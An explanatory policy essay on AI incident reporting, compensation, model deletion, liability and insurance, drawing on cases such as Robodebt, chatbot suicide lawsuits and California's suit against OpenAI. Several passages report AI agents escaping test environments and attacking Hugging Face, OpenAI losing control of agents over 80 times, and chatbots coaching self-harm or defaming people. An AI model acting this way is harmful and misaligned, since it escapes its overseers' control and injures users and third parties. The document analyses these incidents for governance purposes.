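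Investigators also need to account for incidents caused by many agents acting together. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes each failure. A form with space for only one faulty system would have been poorly suited to reporting the attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents.

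In September, California's governor signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which refers to AI agents working together to defeat companies' security. It directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Fischer and Presta still called the reporting definition narrow at the end of November.

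### Too many reports

A broad reporting duty could produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. Investigations are the main expense, though, and the state can choose how many to conduct. If a state receives 5,000 short reports a year and an official needs 15 minutes to sort each one, sorting takes 1,250 hours, less than one full-time job. Investigating 50 of them for 200 hours each takes another 10,000 hours, or about six people.

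A hurried official sorting reports may still put a vital warning among the trivial ones. Clear categories and software that finds similar reports help with this. Reporting also burdens companies, especially if engineers have to write a long report while trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice in such cases, with a full report after the company has dealt with the incident. They would let companies report many less-urgent events periodically.

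### Legal exposure

A candid report might describe what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that these details would help prevent the next incident, but they could also help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November, so companies have reason to worry about this. Their lawyers may advise them to report as little as the law allows.

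Under the EU's Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect the company from a fine either. Bastians and Herbosch suggest going further with a safe harbour like aviation's, which protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. GovAI recommends piloting one. A softer option is for the AI Office to promise to treat developers who report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

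The case for a safe harbour is strongest for near misses. Nobody has been harmed, so no victim loses anything if the regulator waives a fine, and the report may prevent a death. The case is weaker once someone has been hurt. A bereaved family may have nothing left to seek except compensation and an honest account, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid a claim by reporting the incident. The safe harbour could cover regulators' fines and leave victims' rights intact. It should also exclude companies that conceal evidence or ignore repeated warnings.

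Penalties for not reporting incidents also matter, but they work only if someone can find out that an incident went unreported. SB 53 protects employees who in good faith report a serious danger or a breach of the law, according to the California Legislature. The Assembly removed contractors from that protection, which is unfortunate because contractors may see failures that employees don't.

### Secrecy

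Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A public report about an unfixed flaw could help attackers, and a full account of a test might reveal trade secrets. California therefore takes reports confidentially, through a portal open to developers and the public (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). LawAI says the public will get only aggregate information.

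Too much secrecy makes an incident report less useful. California can pass incident reports to other parts of the state government and to federal authorities, but SB 53 doesn't let it share them with other developers whose models might fail in the same way. In the example of ten accidents, suppose only two of the nine later accidents would happen at the company that reported the first. If only that company learns from the report, the lessons prevent 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 accidents instead of 5.4.

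LawAI proposes sending confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness and publishing anonymous findings. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, competitors will often guess whose incident it was. That may embarrass the company, but an alert can explain how agents escaped from a test without revealing how the company trained its model.

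## Compensation, liability and deletion after the harm

Alerting other developers may prevent the next accident, but it does not help the people already harmed. They depend on remedies, and most AI governance frameworks contain few rules about remedies.

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) asks developers to rectify harm only "if possible", so they can count even a fatal incident as "resolved". They must update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a man's death and the developer fixes the fault by 1 March. The developer can send its final report in April and close the case. Its first report has to describe the harm and identify the victim, but the Code's reporting rules don't require it to pay his family or even contact them.

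A document about systemic risk must allow cases to be closed, and if "resolved" required full repair, every fatal incident would stay open forever. But the term describes only the developer's position, so a victim's family has to rely on other laws.

### What a remedy can do

A remedy can restore what someone lost, as when a bank grants a loan it wrongly refused. When restoration is impossible, a remedy can offer a substitute, usually money or an apology. It can also limit the spread of the harm, by removing an image or changing stolen passwords, or deter other people from causing the same harm.

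One event may call for several of these remedies. If an app makes a fake nude of a schoolteacher and her pupils see it, no remedy can make them forget it. But a website can delete the picture, the app's owner can pay for her therapy, and a large fine may persuade the owner of a similar app to shut it down.

Compensation can matter more when a harm is permanent, even though it cannot undo the harm. A patient left paralysed by a faulty AI system may need carers for 40 years. At €60,000 a year, that care costs €2.4 million, and without the money his life will be much worse than it has to be.

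### Two benefits scandals

For more than ten years, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small paperwork mistake. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and people lost homes, jobs and marriages.

AI was only part of the cause. From 2013, a self-learning model gave benefit applications a risk score, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised it for using applicants' nationality as a factor. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly. The model led officials to some of the victims, but many investigations began with officials' suspicions about particular childcare agencies. Most of the harm probably came from a rule, made by people, that a family had to repay the whole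 benefit over a small mistake.

In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Suppose a couple had sold their home for €200,000 in 2014 to pay a false debt, and a similar home cost €340,000 by 2021. The payment would cover about a fifth of the difference. Parents could claim more if they showed larger losses, but that took longer, and the government was still working through claims in 2025.

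Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents in care. When it later compared affected families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made placements more likely, so it would be wrong to blame the benefits system for all of them. But where a false debt helped break up a family, no payment can give a child back the years spent in foster care.

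Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by simple averaging, without machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January. The calculation gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so the government told her she had claimed too much. People in her position then had to prove that they hadn't, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

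The government announced refunds in May 2020. It returned the roughly A$751 million it had collected from about 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining debts. A court settlement the next year added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 each if split equally among 400,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The refund almost fully repaired the harm to someone who had paid A$2,000 and could spare the money. But two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. One of the men died in January 2017, more than three years before the government announced refunds.

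In both countries, a pause in debt collection would have helped more than a larger compensation payment later. If an agency can't collect a disputed debt until an independent person has checked it, a family can keep its home while officials correct the mistake. The agency may lose some money to people who cheated, but it can usually pursue them afterwards.

Robodebt is also a warning against relying on AI law alone. The EU AI Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so a similar scheme in the EU would probably fall outside the Act even if it did the same harm.

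### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. The family later reached a mediated settlement, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026).

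OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of a 16-year-old sued it in August 2025 over their son's death. At least eight states have sued the company over harm linked to ChatGPT, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

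These cases are hard to prove because a suicide usually has several causes. A teenager may have been depressed before he used a chatbot, and the company can argue that he would have died anyway. Saved conversations can help either side, since they may show that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents or that it repeatedly gave him a crisis line's number.

A successful lawsuit can pay a family's costs and reveal facts that the company would have kept private. It may also protect other children. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The families' lawsuits probably played a large part in that decision, though the company also faced pressure from regulators.

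Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and told the court that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company was once valued at a billion dollars but had also struggled to bring in revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Disney has agreed to buy some of its assets for $20 million.

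Bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits, and people with injury claims are generally paid after lenders who hold collateral. If $20 million is left for claims that total $200 million, a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000, unless an insurer or another defendant paid the rest.

The sale could also pass the danger to a new owner. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the company, its product or its users' data must address safety and privacy. Their notice reserves the right to object later but doesn't block a sale. It's still useful because a buyer might otherwise acquire millions of private conversations, many of them with children.

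### Removing intimate images

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against those that don't comply.

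Suppose 11 people have seen a fake nude when the victim complains, and the number doubles every six hours.

| When the platform removes it | People who have seen it |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 11 |
| After 6 hours | 22 |
| After 24 hours | 176 |
| After 48 hours | 2,816 |

A platform could therefore obey the law and still let most of the harm happen. Real images don't spread this regularly, and many reach only a few people, but the first hours often matter most. A platform could hide the image as soon as someone complains, then use the 48 hours the law allows to decide whether to delete it.

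Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that even 48 hours is too short to check a request properly. A platform that fears a penalty may remove lawful pictures, and someone could use false complaints to silence a critic. The objection is serious, but a platform can restore a lawful picture it has removed, while it can't undo the harm from a fake that people have already seen. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for penalising false complaints and offering a quick appeal than for leaving images up.

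Victims can also use digital fingerprints, short codes computed from an image. With the free service StopNCII, a victim creates the code on her own device without sending anyone the picture, and participating platforms block uploads that match it. The system can miss heavily edited copies and can't block copies sent through a private messaging app that hasn't joined.

The EU backs its new ban on "nudification" apps with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines should deter a large company whose image generator has weak safeguards much more than an anonymous developer, especially one who earns €200,000 a year from outside the EU. App stores and payment companies may be better placed to stop that developer, who needs them to reach customers and collect money.

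### Deleting a model, or part of what it learned

Regulators can also make a company delete the AI models it built from data it should not have used. The FTC has done this several times. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' pictures. A year later, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete any models built from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

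In 2023, the FTC acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Because of false matches, employees had followed, searched or accused people, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. The FTC required the company to delete the images and the models built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. These measures protect future customers but can't undo the harm to people who were already searched or accused.

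Deleting a whole model has the same limits as withdrawing one, since other people keep any copies and outputs they already have. It can also destroy evidence, because investigators may need to run the model to find out why it failed. A court could order that a sealed copy be kept until the case ends. The threat of deleting a very expensive model may deter a company more than a fine would, but a regulator may hesitate to order deletion if hospitals or businesses depend on the model.

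Removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a database, because training adjusts the same parameters for millions of documents and no one person's data is stored in one place. The only fully reliable method is to retrain the model without the data. If training cost €50 million, one deletion request could cost about that much.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that takes less computation than retraining on all the remaining data. The developer splits the training data into, say, 100 equal parts, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about 1% of the computation. But the developer has to choose this design before training, and many small models may perform worse than a single large one. The method also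 saves little if 100 people ask for deletion and each person's data is in a different part.

Other methods adjust a finished model so that it stops giving certain answers. This is fast and takes little computing power, but the information often remains in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods that try to keep the rest of the model working well. The adjusted models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When they stored the models' parameters with less precision, a common way of making a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

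In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) studied models that had been adjusted to remove dangerous knowledge. For one leading unlearning method, further training on only ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge.

For a hosted model, imperfect removal may still be worth having. If a chatbot reveals a woman's home address, the developer can adjust the model and add a filter that blocks the address, and ordinary users will probably never see it again. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the filter and try to recover the address. A regulator that orders "deletion" should therefore specify whether the company must stop the model from revealing the data or retrain it without the data. Only retraining would justify telling the woman that her address is gone from the new model, and copies of the old model may still exist.

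### What EU product liability covers

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It arises after an accident, but companies know about it beforehand, so it can also make them more careful.

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company is liable even if it took reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to identify the mistake that made it defective.

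The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it if it seems likely.

It applies to software but covers only some kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but this no-fault liability does not cover lost money.

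| Harm | Position under the new directive |
|---|---|
| A faulty triage system causes a patient's death | Covered |
| An AI tool erases a private recording of someone's late mother | Covered as destroyed data, though its value is hard to prove |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | Not covered, because the data is for professional use |
| An app makes a fake nude of a teacher | Covered only if the app is defective and causes a medically recognised psychological injury |
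| A translator loses her occupation to AI | Not covered |
| A hiring system discriminates against an applicant | Discrimination alone is not covered |
| A false story changes an election | Not covered |

Other laws may help some of the people left out. The applicant can use discrimination law, and a company that loses its database may have a contract claim against the agent's supplier. The translator and the voters probably have no claim against anyone.

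A company can also generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Developers of new models may try to use this defence, since they admit that they can't fully predict what their models will do. Courts should be sceptical of it when the developer knew its tests were unreliable and released the model anyway.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but in some cases courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. That evidence could have helped the job applicant, who can see that the company rejected her but not how the system scored her. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

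Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026 (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act is sufficient for the risks from AI agents (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

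Kokalari makes a fair point about companies having to prepare for many new rules at once, but the AI Act mostly sets duties and fines, and fines go to public funds rather than to those harmed. If an agent under test breaks into a small company's servers, the company may have to rely on 27 different national laws, and it may struggle to prove what happened inside someone else's laboratory.

### Injunctions, and what California wants from OpenAI

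A court can act before more damage occurs by issuing an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys can face further penalties.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders making the company stop practices the state considers unlawful and remove what it calls a public nuisance. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any resulting profits.

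The penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But the state also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion.

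Court orders matter more than money for preventing irreversible harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A court might, for instance, require OpenAI to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and let outsiders check the isolation, which could prevent an attack whose harm damages could not repair.

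OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It also points to the safeguards it has strengthened and the technical reports it has published since the breach. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

Injunctions have practical limits too. The state sued four months after the breach, and a contested case can take years, though courts can issue temporary orders much sooner. An order also has to be specific enough to enforce without locking the company into today's security methods. An independent technical monitor who reports to the court could help with that. An order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, so a general law would protect more people.

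### When a company can't pay for the harm it risks

Suppose an AI company's next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

But the company has only $5 billion in assets. If the disaster happens, it will lose those and go bankrupt, so its own expected loss is:

0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million

The other $95 million falls on the public. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the company only $2.5 million, so a company that considered only its liability would not buy it.

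A richer company with $50 billion in assets has more to lose. It would save $25 million in expected liability, so it should buy the safeguard. Large AI companies also care about their reputations, and many of their employees don't want to hurt anyone. Still, a rich company could put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. Even the richest company couldn't pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and in the most extreme case there might be no courts left to hear the claims.

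Criminal penalties can apply to managers even if their company has gone bankrupt. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The prospect of prison may deter an executive more than a fine would. But prosecutors usually have to prove intent or serious recklessness beyond reasonable doubt, which would be difficult if hundreds of people had contributed to a decision.

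### Punitive damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay before a disaster for damages that courts could not collect afterward. When a company causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's loss. The extra amount would reflect the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to insure or pay for.

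Suppose the behaviour that creates the $95 million gap also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident with $5 million in damage. The punitive damages would be:

$95 million ÷ 0.10 = $950 million

The company can pay that from its $5 billion. Before the accident, its expected cost rises by 10% of $950 million, or $95 million, which closes the gap. The $20 million safeguard is now easily worth buying, provided it also makes the small accident less likely.

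This is an elegant answer to the problem of bankruptcy, but American courts would probably resist it. Punitive damages traditionally punish malicious or reckless behaviour, and a company might create a large risk without malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. In the example, they are 190 times the compensation. At nine times, they would be $45 million, with an expected cost of only $4.5 million. Legislators could change some of these rules, but the Supreme Court based its limit on the Constitution.

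A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If it put the chance at 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 1,000, the damages would be about ten times too high and could bankrupt the company. The method also works only if a small accident comes first. If a model's first serious failure is the disaster itself, courts will have had no earlier case in which to impose the damages.

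### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer can pay when a developer's own money runs out. The insurer would have a reason to inspect developers and charge less to those with better safeguards.

With $20 billion of cover, the insurer in the example would expect to pay 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million, and would charge at least that. Halving the risk would lower the premium by about $10 million, still too little to make the company buy the $20 million safeguard. The cover would have to be about $40 billion for the saving to match the safeguard's price.

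Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers are pulling back from AI and proposes government measures to build a market. Insurers base prices on past losses, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes. If no insurer will sell the cover a law requires, the requirement becomes a ban. That might be right for a model that could start an epidemic, but it would be absurd for a small company with a harmless scheduling assistant. The required amount should therefore depend on how much harm the model could do.

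*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each company would then lose money if a competitor was careless, and would have the expertise to notice. But a handful of companies could also agree on weak standards that suit them, and a catastrophe large enough to ruin one company might use up the whole fund. A regulator would need to approve the standards and check the reserves.

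American nuclear law offers a partial model for AI liability. It caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains. The cap, now roughly $16 billion, helps victims get money quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. The paper suggests offering AI companies a similar cap if they earn a safety certificate, which could attract companies that would otherwise resist inspection. But a certified company would have less reason to prevent harm above the cap, so the certificate has to require the safeguards that liability would no longer encourage.

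### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn compares this to the rule in many places that the owner of a tiger must pay if it hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took (*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to improve safety*, 2026). Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits a category American courts already have, ultrahazardous activities, because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure (*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, 2026).

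The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). In October, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). However, Anthropic has warned that liability for the actions of autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

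Strict liability has a clear advantage when victims can't see inside a developer's laboratory, because someone hurt by an escaped agent would not have to prove which safeguard a careful company would have used. It would also give the developer a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of yet.

Strict liability doesn't increase the amount a bankrupt company can pay. Suppose victims would have a 40% chance of winning if they had to prove carelessness, and a 90% chance under strict liability. The expected cost to the company with $5 billion in assets would rise from $2 million to $4.5 million, still far below the $100 million of expected harm. Strict liability helps much more when the company can afford to pay for the damage.

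Kahn also warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't supervise the people who use them, so it might stop publishing. That would be a loss for harmless models, though perhaps the right result for dangerous ones. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to offer legal or medical services itself, so that it can control how people use the model. Legislators could reduce both problems by applying strict liability only to the most dangerous abilities and making customers who remove a safeguard share the cost.

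### Records that courts can use

Kierans and colleagues put more weight on documentation. They argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's risk framework can already affect negligence cases in the United States, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it.

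An AI company might have to explain why it ignored a cheap safeguard that NIST recommends, even if its competitors ignored it too. Kierans and colleagues want developers to record how they make safety decisions and how people oversee automated development, and they want outsiders to audit developers' risk management. These records could help a careful company defend itself, or help a victim show that a company knew about a danger.

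Paperwork can also hide problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. Lawyers may also advise engineers not to write down their doubts. A court could discourage this by treating missing records as evidence against the company, much as the EU's new directive treats a refusal to disclose evidence.

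Unlike punitive damages, insurance and strict liability, documentation can change a decision before anyone has estimated the chance of disaster. An engineer who has to write down why a test environment is safe may discover that it isn't. This works only if she has time to check and someone who can stop the test reads what she wrote.

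## A proposed threshold for prevention, and harms that build up without an incident

Insurance, liability and good records give developers reasons to be careful, but for some harms a regulator may want to require specific safeguards in advance. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a threshold for deciding when to do this, called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. It is one author's idea in a preprint and is not binding, but it addresses when a remedy is no longer enough, a question most AI governance frameworks leave open.

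### Three tests and four routes

A harm crosses the Baseline if it meets all three of these tests:

- Non-restorability: nobody can return what was harmed to a state that works as well as before.
- Relational depth: the harm changes whom people trust, or how much standing an institution has, across many decisions and settings.
- Distributional diffusion: the harm spreads through networks faster than a central authority can contain or correct it.

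A fake recording in which a senior election official admits to changing votes would meet all three tests if people shared it millions of times before the election office could respond and if, years later, many voters still distrusted the count and the courts that upheld it.

Non-restorability is close to the working definition of irreversible harm, but Duseja measures it over "governance-relevant time horizons" rather than the time that matters to the people harmed. A housing agency that can rehouse an evicted family within three years may consider the harm restorable, though a child who changes schools twice in that time probably wouldn't.

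The Baseline then sends each harm along one of four routes:

| Harm | Response |
|---|---|
| An AI product causes harm that people can repair | Ordinary remedies |
| An AI product causes irreversible harm that stays local | Strict liability |
| An AI product causes harm that meets all three tests | Precautionary design |
| An AI product works as intended and replaces workers | Economic policy |

Job losses are handled separately because there is no fault to correct. When a publisher replaces its translators with an AI system, the system is working as intended, so recalling it would make no sense.

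Precautionary design consists of four requirements. Companies would have to make human oversight traceable, so that an investigator can see who approved what. In well-defined decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, a system would have to refer a case to a person when its uncertainty passes a level that auditors can check. Apps would add friction, for instance by asking users to open an article before sharing it. Provenance records would show where a picture or recording came from.

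Provenance records would help only partly against the fake recording. The election office can label its genuine recordings, but a forger with an open-weight model won't label the fake. The labels protect voters only once voters have learned to distrust anything unlabelled, and by then they may also distrust a genuine but unlabelled phone video of a policeman beating someone.

Duseja compares the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework, the UK government's white paper on AI regulation and the OECD's incident-reporting framework, with the G7's Hiroshima code for AI developers as a reference point. Duseja finds that they have strong tools for harms that people can detect, contain, trace to a cause and largely repair, but no explicit threshold at which remedies need extra safeguards in advance. This seems broadly right. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion is closer to such a threshold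 than anything in the government instruments.

### Whether false beliefs last

Duseja applies the Baseline to three harms: misinformation made with AI, AI-generated defamation and job losses from automation. For misinformation, much depends on whether people keep believing a false claim after someone corrects it.

Misinformation often continues to influence people to some extent after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a small effect remained after correction. The correlation was 0.05, which would account for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers.

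Researchers disagree about how well corrections work for scientific topics. In a meta-analysis of 75 studies, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw a correction would be better informed than about 54% of those who didn't. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and argued that corrections work. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, and works best with a detailed explanation of why the claim is wrong.

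Corrections also lose their effect over time. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) studied this in two experiments with 6,983 people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts* describes research in which fact-checks of two misleading claims, about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and Kamala Harris's position on police funding, became less effective after about five to seven days. An election office that corrects the fake recording three weeks before the vote should therefore probably correct it again in the last few days.

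The effects of conversations with AI may last longer. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that responded to the evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also found that such conversations weakened false beliefs, but didn't give people a lasting ability to recognise new false claims. Chatbots this persuasive can presumably also convince people of false claims.

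All these experiments test what happens when a correction reaches someone. In practice many believers never see it, so reach can matter as much as persuasion. Suppose three million people believe the recording is real, and a correction reaches 20% of them and persuades half of those. Then 2.7 million still believe it. Doubling either the reach to 40% or the share persuaded to 100% would lower that number to 2.4 million.

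*Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) treats reach as a separate question for this reason, and warns that corrections may stay within like-minded groups or spread only because opponents quote them to attack them. It examined Japanese posts claiming that vaccinated people "shed" vaccine onto others, and found that the misinformation declined and corrections did not backfire. However, correcting people who post misinformation may do little to reduce their later misleading posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examines 20,882 corrections to posts from 17,696 accounts, comparing the four weeks before each correction with the four weeks after.

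Misinformation passes the diffusion test more clearly than the non-restorability test. Corrections can often repair a person's false belief at least partly, but they don't reach everyone, so the beliefs of millions are much harder to repair. The evidence is weakest on relational depth, because experiments with single claims over a few weeks can't show how years of convincing fakes would affect people's trust in courts or newspapers.

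### Whether a reputation can recover

False accusations seem to have more effect than false praise after both are corrected. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (2021) found that corrections cancelled the persuasive effect of positive false claims but not of negative ones. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative claims had affected people more to begin with. If false praise raises someone's opinion of a teacher by six points and a false accusation lowers it by ten, a correction that shifts opinion by six points cancels the effect of the praise but leaves the accused teacher four points lower. The study was about Covid, so it is only indirect evidence about individuals' reputations.

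According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a bare retraction of a false claim works less well than a refutation that offers another explanation. If a chatbot has falsely accused a charity's treasurer of stealing €30,000, a correction that only calls the claim false leaves people wondering where the money went. A better correction would add that the bank sent the money to the wrong account and returned it in May.

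Courts have had few chances to test how well remedies for AI-generated defamation work. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had checked the claim, found it false and never published it, so Walters's reputation was not damaged. That August, Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI-written search summary that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary. If so, damages could make up for those lost sales fairly well, but it would be hard to count the potential customers who never called.

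Most AI defamation probably wouldn't cross the Baseline, because it harms one person or company. A false accusation that reaches only the dozen schools in a teacher's district can still end her career there. Below the Baseline, strict liability would apply, so she would have a better chance of compensation but no extra protection before the harm occurs.

### Places recover, but workers often don't

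When imports from China surged after 2000, factories closed across parts of the United States. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2021 that the surge had levelled off by 2010, but that employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit areas were still depressed in 2019.

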